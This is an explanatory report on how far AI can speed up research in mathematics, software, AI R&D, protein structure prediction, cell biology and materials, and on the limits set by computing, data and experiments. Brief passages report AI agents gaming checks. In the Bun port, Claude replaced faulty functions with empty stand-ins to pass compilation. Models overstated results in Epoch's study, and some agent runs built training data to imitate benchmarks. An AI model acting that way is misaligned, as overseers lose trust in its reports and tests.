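Whether this slows research depends on whether people or AI systems do the next piece of work. An AI system can cite a theorem in Lean without understanding it, and Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the October release already cite the 7/8 result. A growing body of mathematics could therefore build on itself with few human readers. People would find it harder to direct such work, since they choose worthwhile questions partly by understanding why earlier answers were true. Automated research could enormously increase the rate at which theorems are proved while only modestly speeding up human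 understanding.

The strain is clearest in refereeing. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Its programme committee warned that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The number of referees has not doubled, and the committee rationed their attention by limiting each author to five submissions and requiring a video in which an author explains the work.

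Some Lean specialists see a similar danger in translating everything at once. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but expect a hurried one to waste resources and probably do lasting damage. Lean has also changed how mathematicians claim results. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), they can use it as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing a readable explanation.

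Speed has also worsened disputes over credit. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning what method the two were using. OpenAI replied that it had begun after hearing a rumour, that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, and that the pair had reached a related result first. It also said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Mathematicians who fear that an AI company will complete their unfinished ideas within days may stop entering those ideas into its tools, and so lose part of the speed-up.

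The last current limit is computing power. Some searches grow so quickly that even a good method soon needs more of it than is available. One example is the search for elliptic curves of high rank, where rank measures how rich a set of rational solutions a curve has. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

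### What a theorem changes

After a theorem is proved, a technology that uses it still needs a prototype, a product and users. Sometimes no technology follows for a long time. The infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes proof cannot occur in nature, and the proof does not change how useful the equations are for designing aircraft. Leech and colleagues list the practical value of the 7/8 result as "none". The result removes the need for random choices in some methods, including a test for prime numbers, but the versions with random choices are already fast.

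Even a theorem about algorithms may not make computers noticeably faster. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could achieve a lower exponent. They made a similar assumption about n³ for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams strengthened and published in October 2026. The published proof lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest routes.

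Theorists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, and they now need new arguments. The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 per cent of the steps, and extra overhead in the new method could easily cancel that. Halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

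OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, also from October, leaves a similar gap between proof and use. The hypothesis set a minimum for how long computers must take, in the worst case, to solve certain logical puzzles, and researchers used it in hundreds of papers to derive limits on other tasks. Lean has checked the disproof, but as 杨 notes, researchers still have to find the algorithms that would exploit it and turn them into something useful.

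Such follow-up is mostly digital, so AI could speed it up too. A faster algorithm can reach users as soon as someone has programmed and tested it. Some theorems, however, can't be put to use until other technologies exist. The encryption method RSA, published in 1977, depends on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. An earlier proof would not have led people to use RSA any sooner, because the method is of little use without electronic computers.

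## Software and AI research: digital work that still needs computing power

Programmers can test much of their work almost as automatically as mathematicians can check a proof in Lean. They write a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software and check that it does what it should. A test suite guarantees less than Lean, because software can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test. But an AI system can find out within minutes or hours whether its code passes.

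### Rewriting programs and factoring numbers

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code. He moved its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. At the peak, about 64 copies of an unreleased Claude model worked at once. Some wrote code and others looked for faults in it, while Sumner monitored their output and corrected their instructions. The job took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner had expected a small team to need a full year, which would make the speed-up about 33-fold.

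Sumner judged the Rust version by Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so he could run it unchanged on the new code. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms. Earlier, when the code only had to compile, Claude got around this weaker check by replacing some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds.

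After the code was merged, Sumner was still not confident enough to release it. Willison says the port cost about $165,000 at public prices and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using it in June.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months and $120,000 worth of AI use. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which implies a speed-up of three to seven times. A rewrite can be tested against the old program because both should do the same things, whereas people who build something new must first decide what it should do. The speed-up also depends on the engineer's guess about how long the work would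 have taken by hand.

In September 2026, AI agents helped set two records for factoring, the problem of finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. RSA encryption is secure only as long as factoring is too hard. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's Devin agent to factor an 862-bit number on 3 September, and PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) lists the larger of the two factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September.

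The test here is nearly perfect, since anyone can multiply the two factors and compare the result with the original number in a fraction of a second. The computing power goes into finding the factors. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, which shortened the programming, but the factoring still needed machines, and they used ones that would otherwise have been idle. An 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much computing to factor as an 829-bit one, by the usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size. The 1,024-bit keys that some older systems use would take about 30 times as much as an 896-bit number. Weis considers those keys vulnerable to many organisations that own data centres full of graphics chips.

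### When the test is a training run

AI researchers face a similar limit with almost every idea. To find out whether a new training method produces better models, they have to train a model with it, which can take minutes for a small model and months for the largest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tests of AI agents leave out bottlenecks such as the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic improvement has worked.

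*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes alignment research done with short training runs. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as intended, and the team chose ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, submitted the code to a monitor, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared a leaderboard and could build on one another's code. The team disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

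The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks that the agents never saw, one for each failure, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, which the team then implemented. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, this compares the best of roughly 150 scored attempts with ideas the researchers had no chance to revise, so it is better evidence that repeated testing helps than that the agents' ideas were good.

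Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a much less defined task. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model can handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model itself and a separate budget for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, which the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

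The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault without help. Their initial hypotheses resembled the researchers', but the agents dropped these after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and then wrote papers about the negative results. They could consult a reviewing program, but it never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds. They responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused. When the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used its whole budget in two days but made many of the same mistakes.

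Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. But the agents broke simple rules, such as the conference's page limit, so taste is unlikely to be the main reason for the rejections.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

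### Why a score helps, and when it does not

An agent with a reliable score does not need good judgement about which of its ideas will work, because it can try 150 of them and keep the best. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had plenty of criticism to use, much of it similar to the researchers' own, but they had no score for judging which objections were fatal or whether a new approach would do better. A score also has to measure the right thing. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over to other tests. They also excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, such as by building training data to imitate the benchmark.

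Epoch AI's results suggest that a score is not enough when the solution requires a new idea. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar weakness in a task where two models had to train a small image classifier faster. They improved on the starting point by about 23 per cent, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both considered starting the training on smaller images, but neither tried it, and the idea later helped to set a record. People have made deeper changes in such contests. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits them with a new optimisation method that cut training time by 21 per cent in a contest for language models.

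Newer models choose experiments better, at least on small problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked 20 models to improve results on eight AI research tasks. The models proposed experiments, and a separate agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use a single chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. To reach the same score, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempt, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

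This advantage in computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback, so their findings may not apply to the projects where agents have done worst.

For those projects, more chips would not yet help much. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents repeated eight research projects on faster chips, and the average rating of their papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The design of the experiments limited the results. A shortage of computing power should matter more as agents get better at choosing what to test.

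### Could a shortage of chips stop AI from improving AI?

AI companies already hand much of this work to their models. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, although no system can yet design its own successor unaided. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the last stage of training for a smaller model. But METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

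If a future model did, it could discover better algorithms, which would make AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, and those researchers could then discover even better algorithms. Some people expect this loop to cause a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves faster and faster without more chips. The main objection is that researchers still need chips to test each algorithm.

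AI researchers have tended to worry about ideas as well as chips. Those interviewed in 2024 for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Optimists and sceptics still drew this distinction in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Sixteen of the interviews in that study raised possible constraints, including computing, and five mentioned a lack of data. Two participants said that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. Telling them apart often takes an experiment, so a shortage of good ideas may partly reflect a lack of computing power.

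Economists describe the dispute with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily a laboratory can replace computing with cognitive labour, whether human or AI, and still make the same progress. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance through better-designed or smaller experiments. If σ is below 1, extra thinking soon achieves little without more experiments. (Jones's θ is 1 − 1/σ, so θ = −1 means that σ is one half.)

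Suppose this formula gives computing and labour equal weight, and a laboratory's cognitive labour grows a hundredfold while its chips stay the same. If σ is 2, its effective research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is one half, the formula becomes Jones's harmonic mean, and the effort does not quite double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Computing per employee rose so much that the estimate was 2.58, well within the range where an intelligence explosion is possible.

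But the largest models also grew enormously over this period. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried measuring research computing by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

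A made-up example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company buys 100 times as much computing per employee. Measured by the amount of computing, σ is 2. Now suppose that the largest models also need 1,000 times as much computing to train. An experiment on that scale then costs 100 times as much as before, and the company can afford only a tenth as many per employee, so σ is one half when measured by the number of these experiments.

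The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which cannot be determined from purchasing data. There are also only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio would not affect their estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both wrong, especially the lower one. Even the higher estimate fell to 0.89, just below the crucial value of 1, when they calculated computing prices another way.

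### Replies and newer estimates

MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that AI could choose better experiments applies here too. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems are no better than people at using small experiments to predict what will work in large models. *TasteVal* provides some evidence that AI can now get more from a given amount of computing. If that advantage kept doubling every three months, it would grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which doubles about every seven months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the chance of an explosion driven by better choice of experiments alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this substitution naive. Experiments on a single chip also cannot show whether AI systems can predict what will work at the largest scale.

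Tom Davidson and colleagues offer a different reply in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In their model, AI automates research on hardware as well as software. If automation advances fast enough in both, an intelligence explosion can happen in principle even though some tasks remain hard to automate. This weakens the objection that a single hard-to-automate task must prevent an explosion, but it also makes the explosion depend on manufacturing better hardware.

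The same review finds the evidence on computing mixed. It concludes that a software-only explosion is probably impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow, and that nobody knows whether they do. Some new models leave out the computing needed for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, counts only the computing that runs automated researchers, although in practice the researchers and their experiments compete for chips.

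The newest overall estimate comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu. They ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their test multiplies three quantities, and the answer is yes if the product exceeds 1:

Return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms

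They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and the resources devoted to improving them have each grown roughly threefold a year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and get about 6.5 for the third quantity. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

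Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is an average gain of about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the latest models to add more per point than earlier ones did.

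The threshold is just as uncertain as the gain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9. If this is the same quantity that Cunningham and colleagues put at 1, the threshold falls to between 8 and 13 per cent, and the reported gain of 9 per cent might already exceed it. However, some new algorithms work well only in very large models. If most future algorithms are like this, companies will need more chips for training as well as for experiments, and the loop will be weaker than calculated.

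AI companies could measure σ directly by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power, then comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers or twice the chips. If large experiments prove indispensable, the pace of AI research will depend increasingly on the supply of chips, and therefore on factories that take years to build.

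## Protein structures: what a large, clean dataset makes possible

To measure a protein's shape, biologists have to make the protein, purify it and then, for instance, grow it into a crystal and fire X-rays at it. They have no software check like Lean or a test suite. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000. AlphaFold can often predict the shape in minutes without a new experiment, because it learned from measurements that biologists had made and shared over half a century.

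### The archive, the sequences and the contest

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 as a free public archive of seven structures. It now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*. Depositing a structure was voluntary at first, but after crystallographers published guidelines in 1989, most journals came to require it. Depositors later had to submit their measurements too, so that staff could check whether the proposed atomic positions fitted them. A common file format lets any program read every entry.

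This upkeep is cheap. In 2023, the archive's American centre spent about $420 to check and file each new structure. The experiments cost far more. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a web page from that centre, estimates that repeating the experiments would cost over $20 billion, assuming $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. At the same price, today's 260,000 structures would cost $26 billion. Most attempts also fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme designed for high throughput, ran from 2000 to 2017, and fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it chose led to structures in the archive.

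AlphaFold also uses evidence from evolution. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation changes one of them, the protein may fall apart unless a second mutation changes the other to match. Across versions of the protein from many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. This correlation, called coevolution, is a clue to which parts of the chain lie close to each other. Genome sequencing lets biologists compare proteins on a huge scale, and one of the databases AlphaFold uses covers 2.2 billion protein sequences.

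The field had also agreed on how to score a prediction. Since 1994, researchers have held a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes how teams receive the sequences of proteins and predict their structures while other groups determine them by experiment. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Because the experimental structures are unpublished, a program cannot do well by memorising them.

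### What goes in, what comes out and what is missing

AlphaFold 2, the version that transformed the field, starts with a protein's sequence. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. A second table holds the network's working estimate of how each pair of positions relates in space. The network revises both tables in 48 stages, using each to correct the other. It also considers positions in threes, because the distances between three points have to form a possible triangle. The last part of the network turns the tables into coordinates, and the program runs the result through the network again to refine it.

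AlphaFold predicts a position for every atom except hydrogen and estimates how reliable the prediction is at each point along the chain. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 contest its typical error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

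Training took about 11 days. The protein researcher couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), estimates that it would cost about $80,000 at today's prices for computing, which is less than the assumed cost of measuring one structure. The archive held around 140,000 structures at the time, so the data had cost about $14 billion, or 175,000 times as much as the final training run. (The $80,000 excludes salaries and unsuccessful earlier versions.)

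Google DeepMind has since released structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins. These are research results, but limited ones, because a protein's shape does not reveal everything it does. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), by the head of the company's science programme, lists how proteins move and what roles they play among the open questions.

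Even the newer AlphaFold 3, which also models drugs and DNA, predicts a static structure. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* gives the example of a family of proteins that stay open until another molecule binds to them and then close. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape whether or not the molecule is bound. Neither version predicts what a drug will do in a patient, which is one reason AlphaFold has had little effect on how long drugs take to develop.

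The effect on laboratories has been smaller than one might expect from the number of predictions. Mohnen and Gans followed about 530,000 proteins, fewer than 5 per cent of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. They compared proteins whose structures it predicted well with those it predicted badly, before and after its release. For a protein it predicted confidently from end to end, laboratories deposited 41 per cent more experimental structures than they otherwise would have. Many of these showed the protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule, details that AlphaFold 2 could not supply.

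Laboratories did not solve more first structures of proteins than before, and the proteins they did solve for the first time tended to be more similar to those already in the archive. Prediction had become thousands of times faster, while experimental work grew by less than half.

### Do data-rich sciences change first?

AlphaFold's success suggests the hypothesis that AI will first transform the sciences that already have large, carefully curated datasets. Kohli attributes that success to a combination of three things, which are a vast number of possible answers, a clear way to measure accuracy and a rich supply of examples. The hypothesis concerns only the supply of examples, so a fair test needs other fields.

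Weather forecasting also shows what a large, clean dataset makes possible. Meteorologists have measured the atmosphere for decades, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts combined their measurements with a physical model to reconstruct the whole atmosphere hour by hour. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of these reconstructions. GraphCast uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, then repeats the step until it has a ten-day forecast. This takes less than a minute on one chip. In a 2023 comparison, GraphCast was more accurate than the European centre's main conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

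Forecasters also have an unusually good test, because they can compare a prediction with the actual weather within days. The European centre began running its own AI model as a regular service in February 2025, so this field went from research result to product in only a few years. But GraphCast still needs an accurate description of today's weather, which comes from satellites, balloons and a conventional physical model. Chaos also still limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

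A rival explanation of AlphaFold's success is that coevolution was the crucial ingredient, more than the size of the archive. The archive grew from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to 240,000, and investment in the field rose by orders of magnitude, yet couteiral sees only marginal improvement since AlphaFold 2. On this view, coevolution is strong within a single protein but essentially absent between a protein and a drug, because a drug has no evolutionary history.

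An experiment supports this. Researchers took a protein that binds ATP, a small molecule that cells use for energy, and replaced every amino acid in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest one. This removed the parts that hold ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put ATP in the same position. They had apparently learned where ATP usually binds but not what holds it there.

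Coevolution can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaFold 2 also works well on proteins designed from scratch, which have no evolutionary relatives. couteiral replies that designers choose simple, stable shapes, so the program has fewer possibilities to search. In any case, evolutionary sequences are data too, produced by evolution rather than by experiments that biologists had to run. The rival view therefore corrects the hypothesis more than it refutes it, by adding that a large dataset helps only if it contains the information the answer depends on.

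### Cells: many measurements of the wrong kind

Cell biology shows the difference. Biologists have measured which genes are active in many millions of individual cells, and several groups have used these measurements to train foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. One important task is predicting how a cell will respond when someone changes a gene. A model that did this reliably would replace many laboratory experiments and help identify drug targets.

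Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with very simple rules. They used data from human cancer cells in which experimenters had made 100 genes more active individually and 124 pairs of genes more active together. The models trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the activity of other genes after the remaining 62 double changes.

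The simple rule added the effects of the two single changes on a logarithmic scale. If boosting one gene doubled another gene's activity and boosting a second gene tripled it, the rule predicted that boosting both would multiply it by six. Every deep-learning model made substantially larger errors than this rule. The rule cannot detect interactions, where the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested for those separately. None of the models was better at finding them than the assumption that the cell would not change.

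In a further test, some of the models had to predict the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in their training data. None consistently did better than predicting the average result of the other experiments. The best method was a simple linear one trained on gene changes in a different type of cell. Training on the large atlases of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit, so for this task a modest collection of experiments was more useful than millions of observations.

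The study used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and later work has made its conclusion less certain. On larger datasets, with about 2,000 gene changes in each of four cell lines, the foundation models differ greatly in how much they help. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better than the simple methods on some measures in newer comparisons, and describes the question as undecided.

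Other recent results are less favourable. In the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict the effects of gene changes, simple models trained on averages over many cells did well. LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, recalls that none of the many elaborate deep-learning methods he tried beat his own simple one. The winning team, however, combined a foundation model with features from averaged data. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, tested whether predictions from four models, including the Arc Institute's newer STATE, could help work out which genes control which. They found that the models exaggerated the effects of gene changes and made this harder.

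Part of the difficulty is the number of possible experiments. Roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, so 124 pairs cover less than one in a million, and results may differ between cell types. Cell biologists also haven't agreed on a score. After the contest, LaPierre asked which measures to use and what people want from a virtual cell. CASP had settled the equivalent questions for proteins long before AlphaFold.

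### Materials: missing details and missing failures

The published literature on materials is also large, but Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and co-founded Periodic Labs, argues that it is poor training data. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, he recalls that an engineer at the company found that published values of one physical property ranged over many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values could at best reproduce the spread, and more training would not help it identify the right one.

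Papers also leave out details that another laboratory would need. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview, gives Liam Fedus's example of the phrase "we synthesised this material", which omits countless choices about how to do it. Two groups can perform what looks like the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Fedus says old data are of little use unless the record also explains what the researchers were trying to do and whether it worked.

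The third defect is that researchers seldom publish failures. Suppose that nine recipes in ten fail to produce the intended material and only the successful ones reach the journals. A model trained on the journals would have little basis for telling good recipes from bad, because every recipe in its training data would be one that worked. These gaps are real, though Fedus has a commercial reason to stress them, since Periodic Labs is building a laboratory to fill them.

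The Protein Data Bank contains hardly any failed experiments either, but their absence matters less because AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape rather than whether an experiment will work. Each entry shows the shape of one protein, and recording that another protein failed to crystallise would not make that shape any clearer. A chemist who wants to predict whether a recipe will work needs examples of both successes and failures.

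### Mathematics: a checker in place of an archive

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the hypothesis. Lean's library has only about as many theorems as the Protein Data Bank has structures, yet AI systems have gone far beyond it. Systems such as AlphaProof make their own training data by having Lean check their attempts. The rejected proofs provide examples of failure, which materials science data lacks, and generating them takes some computing time.

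AlphaFold 2 also learned partly from its own output. Jumper and colleagues used an early version to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins, then used its most confident predictions to help train the final version. Three quarters of the examples in that training were predicted structures. This considerably improved accuracy. The program could learn to use its existing knowledge more consistently, but nothing independent checked its predictions, so a confident mistake could end up in the training data. Mathematical systems can keep learning from their own output for much longer because Lean rejects false proofs, however confident the model is.

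Models that work on mathematics are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they do not start without data. But their example suggests a better version of the hypothesis, which is that AI should transform a field early if the field has either a relevant archive or a cheap and reliable way to check results. Software has both. Cell biology has a big archive, but most of it is relevant to other questions, and checking a result takes a laboratory experiment.

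### Data as stored experiments

This makes it doubtful that data is a separate bottleneck. The Protein Data Bank holds the results of physical experiments that biologists did before anyone knew how AI would use them. AlphaFold benefited from the decades other people had already spent getting through the physical bottleneck, more than it removed that bottleneck. A field with no such archive has to do the experiments first, and some data, such as 39 years of weather records, takes serial time that no budget can shorten.

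So a stored dataset may also give a field one large jump followed by slower progress. Once AI has learned what it can from the existing data, further progress depends on new measurements, as couteiral's account of proteins since AlphaFold 2 suggests. A forecast that assumed the speed of the jump would continue would then be much too optimistic.

Some of the data shortage, though, exists because materials scientists left a great many failed experiments unrecorded. Recording them would have cost a tiny fraction of what the experiments did. Checking and filing a protein structure, for example, costs $420, less than 0.5 per cent of the cost of measuring it. Better rules for sharing data could therefore make future experiments much more valuable without speeding them up. AI could help by reading old notebooks and putting their contents into a common format, but it could not recover details that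 nobody wrote down, such as a furnace temperature.

New programmes are trying to collect data that existing archives lack. OpenBind, a project at Britain's national synchrotron, plans to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins and how strongly they bind. couteiral reports a target of a couple of thousand structures a week. At 2,000 a week, OpenBind would produce as many structures in two and a half years as the Protein Data Bank has gathered since 1971. Robots make this rate possible by preparing many crystals of the same proteins with different molecules, which is far easier than solving the structure of a new protein each time. Drug companies already hold similar data privately. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* describes a consortium that plans to train a model on thousands of its members' unpublished structures.

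Laboratories left to themselves may not collect the data that the next AI systems need most. Mohnen and Gans found that after AlphaFold 2, laboratories deposited fewer structures with new folds or from unexplored families of proteins. In their view, a laboratory cannot capture the full value of a structure far from anything known, which may help later models a great deal while doing little for the laboratory that paid for it. This is an argument for public programmes that choose experiments partly for their value as training data.

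The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, announced by the US Department of Energy in autumn 2025. It aims to connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI tools and datasets across the country, and to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That would be a considerable achievement, but far short of the tenfold speed-up Jones uses as his threshold.

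AZoM's *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes two of the instruments that will supply the data. An X-ray laser in California will take rapid pictures of atoms and molecules in motion, producing up to 40 terabytes a second. At that rate, a year of continuous operation would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks, so software will have to filter the data as they arrive, and the discarded data won't be available to later models. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory will send out about 7 million alerts a night for changes in the sky and gather up to 30 petabytes (30,000 terabytes) over its ten-year survey. AI can sort the alerts as they come in, but astronomers will have to wait ten years for the complete record.

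## New materials: millions of predictions, few confirmed substances

A new battery or chip material usually starts as a proposed crystal, a repeating arrangement of atoms. Researchers have to predict that the crystal would be stable, make it, confirm that the sample is the crystal they wanted, and test whether it does anything useful. A factory then has to produce it cheaply and consistently. AI has greatly sped up prediction but has done much less for the later steps.

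### How long each step takes

A conventional simulation of one crystal often takes days, a materials scientist told Dairaghi for *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. Anyone with a large enough AI model can now generate millions of designs in minutes, according to Winn (2026) in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*.

Making a material is far slower than predicting one. Another scientist told Dairaghi in 2024 that a chemist can produce one or two materials in five years. An attempt may need only a few hours in a furnace, but chemists often must try many recipes. They usually identify the product by X-ray diffraction, which is fast, but experts can disagree for years about how to interpret the result.

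A laboratory can measure how well a sample conducts electricity soon after making it, but testing durability takes longer. If a battery material has to survive ten years of daily charging, testing it over 3,650 cycles takes five months even when engineers shorten each full cycle to one hour, because the cycles must run one after another.

Getting a material into a product usually takes years longer. In 2011, the US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated that a new class of materials typically took 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. If prediction took up two years of a 15-year programme, making it instant would speed up the programme by only about 15 per cent.

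### What GNoME predicted

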